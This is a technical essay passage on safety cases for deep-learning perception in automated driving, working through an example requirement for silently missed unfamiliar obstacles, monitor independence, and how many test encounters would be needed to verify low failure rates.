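In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, list technical properties of deep learning that make it hard to argue that a system is safe. They then discuss what could reduce each problem and which remedies are still missing.

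*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) extends earlier work of this kind to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open-ended world the car drives in, the data, the properties of the network, and how engineers evaluate it. The purpose is to make developers state which concern a remedy addresses and to what extent.

Uncertainty estimates look useful but limited under this scheme. They can help with unfamiliar objects, a problem of the open-ended world, and with overconfidence, a property of the network. They do not correct wrong labels in the training data, and they make evaluation harder because engineers must test the estimates as well as the network's answers.

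### A requirement that a test can fail

A testable requirement needs a definite situation, a measurable failure and a limit. The following invented example borrows its distance from Hawkins:

*When an object of a type absent from the training data is in the car's path and within 80 m, the car shall miss it without warning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. In ordinary driving, the car shall raise no more than one false alarm in ten hours.*

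The car "misses" an object if its perception system does not report an obstacle there. The warning comes from a monitor, which can use any method. Driving past a mattress counts as one encounter, even if the car takes 50 images of it. The second sentence prevents a manufacturer from passing the test with a monitor that warns all the time.

The rate of silent misses is

p(silent miss) = p(miss) × p(monitor silent | miss)

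Suppose the perception system misses 1% of unfamiliar objects, and the monitor gives no warning in 10% of all encounters with such objects. If the two were independent, 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, of encounters would be misses without a warning. But if the monitor gives no warning for 60% of the misses, the rate is 0.6%, six times as high.

| Objects missed | Monitor silent on misses | Missed in silence |
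|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The monitor's overall record does not reveal the difference. If it stays silent on 60% of the misses and about 9.5% of the other encounters, it is still silent in 10% of the total:

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.095 ≈ 0.10

If the monitor uses the same camera and training data as the network it checks, it is likely to raise no alarm when the network misses an object. Aravantinos and Schlicht make the more general point that redundancy reduces failures only if the redundant parts fail independently.

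Engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitor fails to warn of a miss, and misses are rare. A thousand encounters with a 1% miss rate provide only about ten. Even if the monitor warned about all ten, the true rate at which it fails to warn of misses could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

### How many encounters the proof takes

Testers can instead count silent misses directly. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 1 in 10,000:

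n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

The test therefore takes about 30,000 encounters if there are no silent misses, and about 47,400 if there is one. The calculation is the same kind as the one for safe drives by steering networks, except that each trial needs an unfamiliar object.

Public benchmarks are far too small to verify a very low rate of silent misses, in which a system misses an obstacle without signalling uncertainty. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan contains 388 obstacles. A system with no silent misses on that track would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that its silent-miss rate was below 0.77%, or about 1 in 130. Even that bound is optimistic, because the obstacles belong to only 31 types and are not fully independent.

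A large fleet could collect enough encounters quickly. If a car meets one unfamiliar object every ten hours, 30,000 encounters take 300,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would cover that in ten days. However, a silent miss produces no warning, and it causes no collision if the car passes beside the object. Engineers would need another way to find these misses, such as a separate sensor or people who review recordings.

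They would also have to repeat the test after retraining the network, since retraining changes its errors and its uncertainty, as it did for Kendall and Gal's depth network. They could avoid most of the driving by replaying the recorded encounters through the new network. But once developers have used those recordings to improve the network, the objects in them are no longer unfamiliar to it, so somebody has to withhold some recordings from the developers.

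### The case against a requirement

Critics can object that nobody can verify a monitor on hazards that nobody thought to test. 30,000 encounters with sofas and mattresses would reveal little about how it handles floodwater, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 would apply only to the mix of objects in the test.

This objection is correct about the number, but a test can still expose a bad monitor. Testers can keep the test objects secret from developers and replace them regularly, as Blum and colleagues did. A monitor that fails on those objects is unlikely to be reliable on stranger ones. Tests of ordinary pedestrian detection also depend on how closely they resemble the road, and nobody thinks manufacturers should skip them for that reason. The objection is much stronger against a rule that demands a correct value for epistemic uncertainty, because nobody has a correct value to compare it with.

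False alarms and excessive caution are a more practical problem, as the frozen cars in Li and colleagues' simulations and Waymo's backlog in San Francisco showed. A badly written requirement could push manufacturers towards more of both, since regulators may notice a missed hazard more readily than thousands of needless stops.

The example's limit on false alarms addresses this, and a car can reduce the harm further by responding gently at first. Caution does not always hurt performance either, as Shithil and Liu showed with a robot arm. But no detector discussed so far has been shown to meet both parts of the example requirement on real roads. Requiring manufacturers to measure and publish both rates would be a more realistic first step than enforcing a limit.

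Simpler measures may also prevent more crashes than uncertainty estimates do. A map-based restriction could have helped at Williston, and continuous tracking or Volvo's emergency braking could have helped in Tempe. A manufacturer that focuses on uncertainty estimates while neglecting such measures has its priorities wrong.

Those measures should come first for known dangers, but they do not remove the need for detection. Waymo's vehicles still entered flooded streets after the company had restricted where they could drive. A vehicle limited to clear weather has to detect when fog arrives. When redundant sensors disagree, the vehicle needs a rule for deciding between them. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest that uncertainty estimates could help with that decision, but they leave the details to future work.

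The strongest objection applies only to the narrow rule, which would require estimates of epistemic uncertainty. SAFe and other leading detectors of unfamiliar objects do not produce such estimates, so the rule could exclude them or make manufacturers add an ensemble that contributes nothing. If testers can measure silent misses and false alarms directly, it is better to limit those and let manufacturers choose the method.

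A rule about method is easier to defend when the result cannot be measured. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that safety standards already prescribe how engineers must develop and test ordinary software, because its failure rate is hard to estimate. A similar rule for neural networks could require manufacturers either to estimate epistemic uncertainty or to justify in the safety case what they use instead.
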